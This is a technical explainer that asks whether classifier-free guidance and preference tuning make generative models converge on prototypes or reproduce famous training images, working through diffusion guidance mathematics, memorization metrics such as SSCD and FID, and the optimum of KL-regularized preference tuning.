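# Do guidance and preference tuning push generative models toward famous examples?

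## The claim, the models and the measures

Generative models are programs that produce new images or text after training on very large collections of existing ones. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model returns something that fits it, but the result is sometimes far more specific than the request. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the words "videogame, plumber" are enough to make image generators draw Mario, Nintendo's mustached character, although a plumber in a video game could look like anyone.

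One possible explanation is sharpening, the adjustments developers make on top of a model's basic training so that its outputs look better and follow the prompt more closely. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence while the model is making an image. Preference tuning and aesthetic tuning retrain the model toward outputs that people rate highly. If this explanation is right, a sharpened model will tend to produce the most typical or most famous item in its training data when given a generic prompt, one that names a kind of thing but no particular work, character or person.

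### A chain of three links

The claim is right only if three things are true. First, sharpening must reduce variety, meaning how much the outputs for a prompt differ from one another. Second, the narrower set of outputs must cluster around a prototype, an output made of the most common features of its kind. For "a lighthouse", that might be a striped tower on a rock at sunset. Third, the prototype must coincide with a famous exemplar, one particular well-known work, photograph or character, so that a model producing the typical lighthouse reproduces a real picture of one.

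A model can lose variety without its output becoming more typical. In a toy example from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), stronger guidance squeezed each of three classes of data into a smaller region, but that region shifted away from the other classes instead of settling at the middle of its own. A model can also produce a highly typical image without copying one from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues prompted the image model Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got an entirely recognizable Obama. The nearest training images were more than 0.3 away on a scale from 0 (identical pixels) to 1, whereas the model's copy of a picture of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz was only 0.031 from the original.

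Characters complicate the last link because Mario can appear in any pose, size or setting, so an image can be unmistakably Mario without matching any training picture. Whether that counts as reproducing a famous exemplar depends on whether the exemplar is the character or one drawing of him. The plumber case is striking because of the character, but most research on copying has looked for individual pictures.

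### How the models produce an output

Most of the image generators that researchers have studied for copying are diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues describe them as "nothing more than image denoisers", and the description is nearly literal. In training, the developer takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t runs from 1, where the picture is clean, down to 0, where only noise remains. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction over many pictures and noise levels. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it and repeats, often for about 50 steps. The layout emerges in the early steps, before the detail. Since each run starts from different random noise, the same prompt normally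 gives a different picture.

The mathematics of guidance describes the same process in terms of the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of probability, ∇ log p(x). If probability is a landscape over all possible images, the score is an arrow at each point showing the steepest way uphill. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score indicates how to nudge a sample toward more likely regions. The predicted noise is approximately the score multiplied by minus the noise level, so removing predicted noise amounts to stepping uphill. Each noise level has its own landscape. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), scores at high noise give coarse global direction and scores at low noise give local refinement. An unguided model that has learned these scores well produces a random image, with likely images turning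 up more often than unlikely ones, rather than always producing the single most likely image.

Language models, by contrast, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary, a formula converts those numbers into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program divides the numbers by T before converting them, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

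Diffusion models have no equally convenient control. Ho and Salimans note that the obvious substitutes, scaling up the score or adding less noise during generation, both give blurry, low-quality images. They proposed classifier-free guidance, here called "guidance", to get the effect that low temperature has in other models, which is better individual samples but less variety.

### Guidance

Guidance needs a network that can predict noise both with and without a prompt. Developers get one by replacing the caption with an empty placeholder in a fraction of training steps, typically a tenth. At each step of generation the program then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, write the rule in this form:

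guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, without guidance, and larger values push the result past that prediction. If the network predicts 0.20 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well beyond either prediction. Not all papers use this scale. Ho and Salimans use a weight w equal to s − 1, so their w = 1 corresponds to s = 2.

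According to Lai and colleagues, a guidance scale above 1 usually makes outputs match the prompt more closely and vary less. Determining exactly which kinds of variation are lost requires mathematical analysis.

### Preference tuning and aesthetic tuning

Guidance acts only while the model is generating an image, and a user with access to the setting can turn it down, whereas preference tuning changes the model itself.

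Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People, or sometimes another model, look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model r, a second network that gives each output a number. The difference between two numbers sets the predicted chance that one output beats the other:

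P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Reinforcement learning then changes the generator so that its outputs earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using the original model as the reference point. Diffusion-DPO applies this method to images. Lai and colleagues note that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, so training can exploit its flaws. How far the reward can narrow the outputs depends on the strength of the penalty.

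Aesthetic tuning is a related method for image models. Developers either continue training on pictures selected for their looks or train the model to raise a score that predicts beauty. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the first, simpler kind. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's developers first trained it on more than 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and then on 600 million that had passed an aesthetic filter. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a standard test model in research on copying, so an experiment that varies only its guidance scale starts from a model that already has some aesthetic tuning.

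### Two meanings of "sharper"

"Sharper" can describe a picture with crisper edges and finer detail, or a probability distribution that puts more of its weight on fewer outcomes. Complaints that tuned models look "too polished" or "always draw the same thing" may refer to either kind of sharpness, and one can increase while the other decreases.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that seeks out the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest probability. The sampler returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its probability. On one dataset, the model's probability estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, with simpler images scoring as more probable.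 *Devil is in the Details* (2025) uses low probability as a measure of how much detail an image contains.

So a crisp image is not evidence that a model's distribution has become more peaked. The result also rules out a crude version of the three-link claim, in which sharpening drives a model to its most probable image, which is a famous one. For the models in this experiment, the most probable images were plain, and the cartoons among them resembled nothing in the training set. These images are closer to prototypes than to exemplars. If guidance or tuning does lead to famous works, the cause must be something other than the images' raw probability.

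### Verbatim and template copies

Copying here means that an output closely reproduces a training item or its layout. Memorization means that the model has stored enough to do this, whether or not a given prompt brings it out.

A verbatim copy reproduces nearly the whole training image, while a template copy keeps the composition and changes some details. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, called template copies "template verbatims". His typical case is an online shop's photograph of a furnished room that appears in the training data many times, each time with a different carpet color. The model reproduces the room and varies the carpet. A prompt for one carpet may bring back the picture that belonged to another, so comparing an output only with the image that originally carried its caption can miss a copy.

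Removing duplicates from the training data reduces exact copies more than template copies. Webster extracted 71 exact copies and 45 template copies from Stable Diffusion 1, whose developers had not removed duplicates. He extracted 4 exact copies and 21 template copies from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had. A standard duplicate search leaves the carpet pictures in the training data because no two are the same, so the room they share still appears repeatedly.

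Pixel-level copying can be the smaller part of memorization, even for prompts known to trigger memorized images. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, generated 1,826 images from such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found only 39 pixel-level copies, of 5 different originals. Most of the remaining memorization was of layout.

Neither kind of copying implies that the copied picture is famous. Repetition in the training data can make an obscure picture, such as a carpet advertisement, easy to copy. A famous subject may be photographed from thousands of angles, with no single picture dominating.

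### What the measures can miss

The simplest measure of variety is pairwise distance. The experimenter generates many outputs for a prompt, converts each into a list of numbers with a neural network and averages the distances between them. Entropy measures variety among outputs that fall into categories. A model that draws ten breeds of dog equally often has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and one that always draws a golden retriever has an entropy of zero, even if every retriever is in a different pose. Pairwise distance has the opposite weakness, since meaningless differences raise it. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) reports that, for scientific images, incoherent samples score best when only diversity is measured, while a collapsed model with little variety scores best on realism.

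The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares the average and spread of the features that a standard recognition network extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. FID mixes quality with variety, so a poor value can come from ugly images or from too few kinds of image. It also barely detects copying. In a toy example in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), a generator that reproduced its training points and one that did not had almost identical values on a distance of this type. Somepalli and colleagues cite earlier work in which image generators that had memorized their data got better FID values.

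Some researchers replace FID's single number with two. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. A drop in recall signals lost variety. These metrics are easier to interpret than FID, but not reliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of them on artificial data where the right answer was known, and every metric failed many of the checks.

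CLIP similarity measures content. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, so it can estimate how well a picture fits its prompt or whether two pictures show the same sort of thing. It is a poor copy detector because it also rates unrelated pictures as similar when their content is alike, such as two photographs of a beach at sunset. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, which was developed for content moderation and trained to match a picture with altered versions of itself. Its score is the similarity between two images' features. Somepalli and colleagues compared SSCD and CLIP on images into which they had planted a piece of another picture. In one such test, where the source objects had been cut out, altered and pasted elsewhere, SSCD reached a retrieval score of 67 out of 100 and CLIP reached 20.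 On a collection of real photographs where the task was to find others of the same category, CLIP scored 62 and SSCD scored 31.

Researchers commonly read an SSCD score above about 0.5 as copying. The line is a convention, and there are errors on both sides of it:

- Jain and colleagues warn of false positives when the generated and real images have very similar descriptions, and *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a training set, shows false matches between different images built on a common template.
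- Template copies can fall below the line. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 of about 0.79 for verbatim copies and 0.43 for template copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which reports the best match, has 0.88 and 0.78. *Finding NeMo* (2024) takes ten images per prompt and uses a best score of 0.7 as the border between the two kinds.
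- A score for the whole image can miss a copied part. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) raises this problem for most existing measures of memorization in diffusion models.

Majhi and Bagchi mainly object that the 0.5 rule has no error rate. They calibrated SSCD scores against control images that the model had not memorized, then applied this calibrated audit and the rule to 61 images from a memorization benchmark. The rule flagged 39 images and the audit flagged 36, but both flagged only 30 of the same images. Much of the disagreement came from what each method counted. The rule flags an image if any output copies it, whereas the audit is based on the median output. Most of the nine images that only the rule flagged were really copied, but rarely, typically in about 7% of outputs. This difference matters for sharpening because if stronger guidance turned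 an occasional copy into the usual result, the median would rise, but the number of images copied at least once might not change.

The standard measure for text is n-gram overlap, the share of an output's runs of n consecutive words that also occur in the training data. Long shared runs are good evidence of verbatim copying, but short ones are often just stock phrases. The method also misses close paraphrases that keep a famous story's plot and characters but change the words, so it is weakest on the textual equivalent of a template copy.

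### Why low variety does not reveal copying

Suppose two models each generate ten nearly identical images of a lighthouse. One has blended thousands of photographs into a standard lighthouse that doesn't exist, while the other is reproducing a well-known photograph. Pairwise distance and entropy are close to zero for both models, because these measures compare the outputs only with each other. Telling the models apart requires searching the training data.

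Low variety is still a useful warning sign of memorization. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 350,000 heavily duplicated training captions and looked for groups of at least ten near-identical images, reasoning that different starting noise should normally give different images. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) found that prompts producing near-identical images are clearly distinguishable from ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the method depends on ordinary prompts giving varied results, so if sharpening makes a model repeat itself on those too, repetition becomes weaker evidence of memorization in the models this report examines.

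Measuring the distance to the training data helps, but a simple version of the test has the same flaw. Majhi and Bagchi drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a bell-shaped distribution in ten dimensions, then generated samples from a narrower bell with the same center, without using the training points. A standard data-copying test, which checks whether generated points lie closer to the training set than held-out points do, still reported copying, because points near the center of a distribution are close to all the others, including the training data. The test gave a value of −9.8, where anything below about −2 would normally count as significant. When Majhi and Bagchi shuffled the "training" and "held-out" labels to test whether the samples were closer to the true training points in particular, they found no evidence of copying (p = 0.91). *PALATE* (2025) describes a similar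 problem with real images. Most of the memorization metrics it examined showed nearly the same trends when a test set that the models could not have memorized replaced the training set.

A sharpened model that drifts toward prototypes closely resembles that narrower bell. Good evidence of copying must show that outputs match particular training items more closely than they match comparable items the model never saw. Evidence about famous exemplars needs more, because neither SSCD nor n-gram overlap measures fame. He and colleagues addressed this by choosing 50 popular characters in advance and having GPT-4V, a vision model, judge whether each image showed the character, which it did with 82.5% accuracy. This method can detect Mario in a new pose, which SSCD might miss, but it cannot establish whether the model copied any particular picture of him.

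## What the mathematics of guidance predicts

Because predicted noise is used as an estimate of the score, the guidance rule implies which outputs should become more likely. Papers usually express this as a formula for a target distribution. Real samplers do not produce that distribution, but the formula is still the best starting point because it shows which outputs guidance favors.

### The target distribution

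Written with scores instead of predicted noise, the guided prediction at scale s is

∇ log p(x given prompt) + (s − 1) × ∇ log [p(x given prompt) / p(x)]

The ratio in brackets is the lift of the output x. A lift of 50 means that the output is 50 times as likely with the prompt as without it. The whole expression is the score of this distribution:

target(x) ∝ p(x given prompt) × lift(x)^(s − 1)

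The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) presents the target in this form, as a tilted version of the ordinary distribution under the prompt. At s = 1 the lift has no effect. At s = 3 each output's probability is multiplied by the square of its lift.

By Bayes' rule, lift also equals p(prompt given x) / p(prompt), so an output has high lift if someone who saw it could guess the prompt. A picture of the Eiffel Tower has high lift for "Paris" because it seldom turns up under other prompts. A gray apartment building may be more typical of the city, but its lift is low because similar buildings appear in pictures of many other places. Guidance therefore makes a common kind of output less common if it is nearly as common without the prompt. The literature often blurs the distinction between typical outputs and high-lift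 ones. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), for instance, describes the target as concentrating on the "dominant modes" (clusters of similar outputs) under the prompt, which the formula does not imply.

A Gaussian (bell-curve) example shows what happens to a single feature. Let x be an image's color saturation, with zero as the average over all images. Without a prompt, x has mean 0 and variance 4. With the prompt "sunset", it has mean m and variance 1. At a scale of 3 the target is

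exp(−3(x − m)² / 2) × exp(+2x² / 8) ∝ exp(−(x − 1.2m)² / (2 × 0.4))

This is another bell curve, with mean 1.2m and variance 0.4. Variety falls, and the center moves past the average sunset, further from the average image. The result is closer to a caricature of a sunset than to a typical one. As the scale rises further, the mean approaches 4m/3, the point of highest lift, and the variance approaches zero.

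The target keeps all the variation in features that are unrelated to the prompt, because those features do not affect the lift. For example, if sunsets are as likely as other pictures to have a boat on the left, the target keeps all the variation in the boat's position.

### A famous character and generic figures

The same formula can choose between kinds of output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's outputs for some prompt show a famous character and 80% show generic figures. Without a prompt, the character makes up 0.01% of outputs and the generic figures 1%. The character's lift is 0.20 / 0.0001 = 2,000, and the generic figures' lift is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. At a scale of 3, the weights are

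- character: 0.20 × 2,000² = 800,000
- generic figures: 0.80 × 80² = 5,120

The character's share rises from 20% to about 99.4%. But if the character made up 2% of all images, its lift would be only 10, its weight would be 20, and its share would fall from 20% to about 0.4%.

| Character's share of all images | Lift | Share at scale 1 | Share at scale 2 | Share at scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 20% | 86% | 99.4% |
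| 0.25% | 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 10 | 20% | 3% | 0.4% |

Lowering the temperature, the corresponding control in language models, favors outputs that are already common under the prompt, whatever the value in the first column. A temperature of one third cubes the two probabilities and rescales them, which reduces the character's probability from 20% to about 1.5% in every row. The guidance target instead favors outputs that are more likely with the prompt than without it.

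Guidance therefore favors works tied to one phrase and disfavors those found everywhere, so the formula does not reward fame itself. This fits the finding, discussed in a later section, that models more readily reproduce artworks with distinctive titles. The effect on Mario is unclear. Few other images fit the words "videogame, plumber" as well, which raises his lift, but he also appears in many pictures with other captions, which lowers it.

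### What samplers produce instead

Guidance does not draw from this target because, at every noise level, it uses the lift of noisy images to tilt a distribution that already contains noise. To reach the target, a sampler would need the scores that result from tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise, and those scores are different. Researchers knew of this flaw, but two papers from 2024 worked out its consequences.

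*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) compares two standard ways of generating an image. Deterministic sampling uses random noise only at the start, while stochastic sampling also adds a little at each step. Both draw from the same distribution without guidance, but they can differ with it, and the paper gives Gaussian cases in which neither matches the target. Its method for deterministic sampling also solves the sunset example. The formulas for stochastic sampling come from *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026).

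| Sunset example at scale 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without guidance | m | 1 |
| Target distribution | 1.2m | 0.40 |
| Stochastic sampling | 1.31m | 0.27 |
| Deterministic sampling | 1.5m | 0.06 |

Both samplers lose more variety and overshoot further than the target formula predicts. The deterministic one even passes 4m/3, the point of highest lift. Bradley and Nakkiran observe that the two methods look similar in practice despite this difference, but do not explain why.

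They also explain that each step of stochastic guidance is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step under the prompt, followed by a small, partly random move toward higher probability under a tilted distribution. The scale of the tilt is 2s − 1, where s is the guidance scale the user sets, so a user who chooses 3 gets a tilt of 5. One such move per step is too few to settle into the tilted distribution, so the result still depends on both the denoising step and the move.

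*What does guidance do?* (2024), by Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, studies classes that don't overlap. If no image could be both a cat and a dog, every cat picture would have the same lift for "cat", so tilting would leave the distribution of cats unchanged. Yet the paper proves, for simple one-dimensional classes, that strong guidance sends nearly all samples to the edge of their class farthest from the other class. This happens because the two classes do overlap at high noise, where a blurry shape is more clearly a cat the less it resembles a dog. Guidance therefore pushes samples away from the other class before the picture has any detail, and the final samples remain displaced.

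Chidambaram and colleagues use "archetypes" to mean the extreme points of a class, such as the least doglike cat, rather than its average members or prototypes. They also proved that if the learned scores contain any error, a large enough guidance scale can carry samples outside the data, which would account for the distorted images that very strong guidance produces. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion by experiment, finding that guidance works by pushing samples away from the boundaries between classes.

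Later work replaced the target with exact descriptions. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived a formula for deterministic sampling in which an output's probability depends on the differences between the two scores along the whole sampling path, so the lift of the finished image alone does not determine that probability. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, showed that guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(prompt given x), a quantity dominated by the worst mismatches, but that some individual samples match their prompts less well.

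### When distortion sets in

These examples have one or two dimensions, while an image has thousands. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argued that the distortion is largely an artifact of low-dimensional examples. They guided samples toward one of two Gaussian clusters. In 2 dimensions the samples overshot the cluster's center and bunched together, but in 200 dimensions the effect practically disappeared.

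Guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The predictions differ while the noisy image could still belong to either cluster, but once its class is determined they agree, and guidance has no further effect. In high dimensions, well-separated clusters become distinguishable while there is still a lot of noise. Guidance therefore speeds up the choice of class, but the sampler still has time to recover the correct distribution within that class.

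Ventura and colleagues showed that this result depends on the number of classes. They considered e^(βd) Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, where β is a fixed positive number. With β = 0.1, there are about 22,000 classes in 100 dimensions and about 485 million in 200. When the number of classes grows exponentially with d, several classes remain plausible until late in the process. The sample settles on one too late for the distortion to be corrected, or never settles on one, so guidance shifts the mean outward and shrinks the variance however many dimensions there are. When the number grows more slowly, the distortion disappears as d increases, as it did for Pavasovic and colleagues' two clusters.

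In the exponential case, the distortion peaks and then declines as the guidance scale increases, because stronger guidance also makes samples settle into a class earlier. Ventura and colleagues found that when classes vary continuously instead of forming separate clusters, as in the sunset example, guidance always expands the mean and reduces the variance, in any number of dimensions.

Text prompts probably resemble the crowded case more than the two-cluster one. "A lighthouse", "a lighthouse at dusk" and "a white lighthouse" describe overlapping sets of images, and the number of possible descriptions is enormous. Ventura and colleagues suggest only that text-to-image models may approach the exponential regime. They found the same pattern of shifting averages and falling variety in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that does not show that the same mechanism causes it. Their calculations assume perfect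 scores, so model errors cannot be the cause of the distortion in their examples.

Their theory also suggests that starting with strong guidance and ending with a scale below 1 could separate the classes without reducing variety. They had not yet tested this schedule with scores learned by a neural network.

### Which kind of output wins

In Ventura and colleagues' mixture, each class is a single cluster, so the theory cannot predict which of several kinds of lighthouse will survive guidance. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), Jin, Shi and Gu studied prompts with several modes of unequal size and divided generation into three stages.

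Early on, noise hides the individual modes, and guidance pulls samples toward an enlarged version of the modes' weighted average, which tends to put them on the larger mode's side. In the middle of the process, the modes separate. Guidance no longer moves samples between them, but few samples are still in a position to reach the smaller modes. Toward the end, guidance squeezes together the samples within each mode, removing fine variation. A model should therefore lose whole kinds of output under strong early guidance and differences in detail under strong late guidance.

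This result and the example in which a character with a 20% share overtook generic figures with 80% have opposite outcomes because they rest on different assumptions. Jin and colleagues proved that the larger mode has the advantage in the case where both modes are equally far from the center of the unprompted distribution, so neither is more common than the other without the prompt. The mode that is more common under the prompt then also has the higher lift, which makes it both the more typical and the more distinctive of the two.

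Even in that case, a character with a minority share can come to dominate if the alternatives are divided among many kinds. Suppose the character has a 20% share, the generic figures consist of 80 kinds with 1% each, and all 81 kinds are equally common without the prompt. The target at scale 3 is then proportional to the cube of each share, so the character's share rises to 99%. If the generic figures were a single kind with 80%, the character's share would fall to 1.5%. A heavily repeated picture can therefore be the dominant mode for a prompt without accounting for most of the outputs.

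*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case where the prompted distribution has many modes arranged at equal distances around a center and the unprompted distribution is a single bell curve. In this model, guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each mode. It also concentrates samples around one image, the one the sampler would produce if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. This concentration has a limit that does not depend on the guidance scale, so some variety survives.

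To test this, they gave the image model FLUX-Klein-9B prompts whose unguided outputs split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from exact zeros can produce badly flawed images, so they started from noise with only its coarse structure removed. As the guidance scale rose, the version that appeared in the resulting image made up a growing share of ordinary outputs, but the other version did not disappear.

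Pfrommer and colleagues call this central image "prototypical". Their result supports the second link in the chain, convergence on a prototype, more directly than an overshooting average does. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) cautions that a shift in the mean does not by itself prove that modes have disappeared. But the central image comes from the model's response to an absence of noise, and the derivation does not require it to resemble a training picture, let alone a famous one.

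### The pull toward the dense core

Most of these accounts explain guidance by what the prompt adds, but Pfrommer and colleagues attribute its effects to the unprompted prediction being a less accurate model of the data than the prompted one. Karras, Aittala and colleagues had already proposed in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) that much of the benefit of guidance comes from this difference in accuracy. Training penalizes a diffusion model heavily for missing any part of the data, so the model spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces strange images from regions it has not learned well. Predicting without a prompt is harder and usually gets a small part of the training, so the unprompted prediction is spread even more widely.

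When a model fits the data less well without the prompt than with it, the ratio of the two learned distributions in the guidance formula falls with distance from the real data, even where the prompt itself makes no difference. Guidance moves samples toward higher values of this ratio, and therefore toward the dense core of the data and away from broken images. The difference in fit can be large. Karras and colleagues' model EDM2-S, trained on the labeled photographs of ImageNet, had an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them (lower is better).

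Autoguidance guides a model with a smaller, less trained version of itself and gives both the same label. It improved the FID (lower is better) from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for ordinary guidance. Since both models had the label, the improvement could not have come from strengthening the label's influence. In another test, two copies of a model were damaged by randomly switching off parts of the network, one copy more than the other. Guiding the better copy with the worse one brought the FID from 4.98 back to 2.55, but guidance did not help when the copies had different kinds of damage.

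In a two-dimensional example with branching data, ordinary guidance removed stray samples but also left whole branches without samples, whereas autoguidance removed the strays and kept the branches. With ImageNet labels, ordinary guidance turned an unusual palace into an idealized one as the guidance scale increased, while autoguidance produced a wider range of compositions. These results suggest that much of the gain in quality comes from the difference in skill between the main and guiding models, and much of the drift toward "canonical" images from the difference in their prompts.

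*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) argues that guidance restores missing variance rather than cancelling errors. A denoiser predicts the average of all clean images that could have produced a noisy one, and these averages vary less than the images themselves. At Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's published scale of 4.5, guidance made the model's denoising predictions less accurate at every step, with up to four times the error. Choosing the scale that restores exactly the right amount of variance gave 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose published setting is 7.5, and closely predicted the settings of ten other models.

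Backour and colleagues argue that restoring variance can reduce variety because the restored variation comes from the errors of one fixed pair of predictions, not from fresh randomness. Those errors are similar for similar noisy images, so when guidance amplifies them, it pushes neighboring samples in the same direction, into the same mode. In a simulation with ten clusters, these shared errors left the samples on fewer clusters, though still on real ones. Nothing in this mechanism favors the most distinctive or most famous cluster.

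### Where the accounts disagree

Better training should weaken the pull toward the dense core, because that pull depends on the unprompted prediction being worse than the prompted one. Lift would remain even if both predictions were perfect, and so would the distortions that Chidambaram and colleagues and Ventura and colleagues derived. If both predictions use the same prompt, the prompt's lift has no role, and only the accounts based on a gap in quality between the predictions predict any effect. Autoguidance shows that guidance still has an effect in this case.

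Lift seems to matter most at high noise, when the model sets the layout and the kind of subject, and model error at lower noise, when it fills in the detail. Backour and colleagues trained a small EDM2 model on ImageNet and compared its predictions with those of a much larger one. At high noise, nearly all of the difference between the labeled and unlabeled predictions was information about the label, and guidance made the FID worse. At lower noise, the model's own errors exceeded that difference, and guidance improved the FID by 4–10%. If guidance steers a generic prompt to a famous character, it is therefore more likely to do so in the early, high-noise steps.

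For famous works, the lift formula and the dense-core account disagree most sharply about a picture that is common under many different captions. The lift formula predicts that guidance makes such a picture less likely relative to outputs that are more specific to the prompt. The dense-core account gives no reason to expect this, because the picture lies in a part of the data that the model has learned well. If the same picture always carries the same caption, both accounts allow it to become relatively more likely, because its lift is high and the model has learned it well. An experimenter could test the two accounts by training models on equal numbers of copies, varying only how many different captions the copies carry, and then raising the guidance scale.

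## What the mathematics of preference tuning predicts

Preference tuning, like guidance, has a target distribution. Its formula is easier to derive than the one for guidance because the developer explicitly sets training to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### The optimum

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the original model's probability of producing output x, q(x) the tuned model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training maximizes

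average of r(x) − β × average of log [q(x) / p(x)]

Both averages run over the tuned model's own outputs. The number β is the penalty weight. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p and equals zero only when the two are identical. Since r(x) is the same as β × log exp(r(x)/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β × average of log [q(x) / (p(x) × exp(r(x)/β))]

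Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between q and a distribution proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β). It is highest when that divergence is zero, so the best possible tuned model is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove the formula this way in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) derives it for diffusion models using calculus. DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum.

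The penalty keeps the original model in the formula. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model that maximizes reward alone can do no better than put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. If several outputs tie for the highest score, producing only one of them is still optimal.

Real training may not reach this optimum. According to *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025), reinforcement learning reaches it in diffusion models only if the developer also optimizes the distribution of starting noise or uses a special noise schedule.

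### From a mild preference to near-certainty

If the reward model predicts correctly that a share w of raters prefer A to B, then exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals w / (1 − w), and the optimum becomes

q(A) / q(B) = p(A) / p(B) × [w / (1 − w)]^(1/β)

Suppose the original model produces A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. Tuning raises the raters' 1.5-to-1 odds to the power 1/β = 10, which gives about 58 to 1, so the tuned model produces A about 98% of the time.

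This is Proposition 3.1 of Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preferences to a power between 10 and 100. For two outputs that were equally likely before tuning, the favored one ends up with these shares:

| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
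|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues also apply the proposition to synonyms. They argue that even if a rater hardly cares which of two words appears in a sentence, the tuned model will nearly always choose the same one. The top row shows that this depends on the penalty, β. With a 51 to 49 preference, tuning makes the model choose the preferred word almost every time when β is 0.01, but only slightly more often than before when β is 0.1. An exactly even split changes nothing at any β.

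The proposition assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the optimum. With more than two outputs, it also assumes that a single score per output can represent those preferences, which rules out raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Amplifying the majority's preference is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error, which a majority vote would remove.

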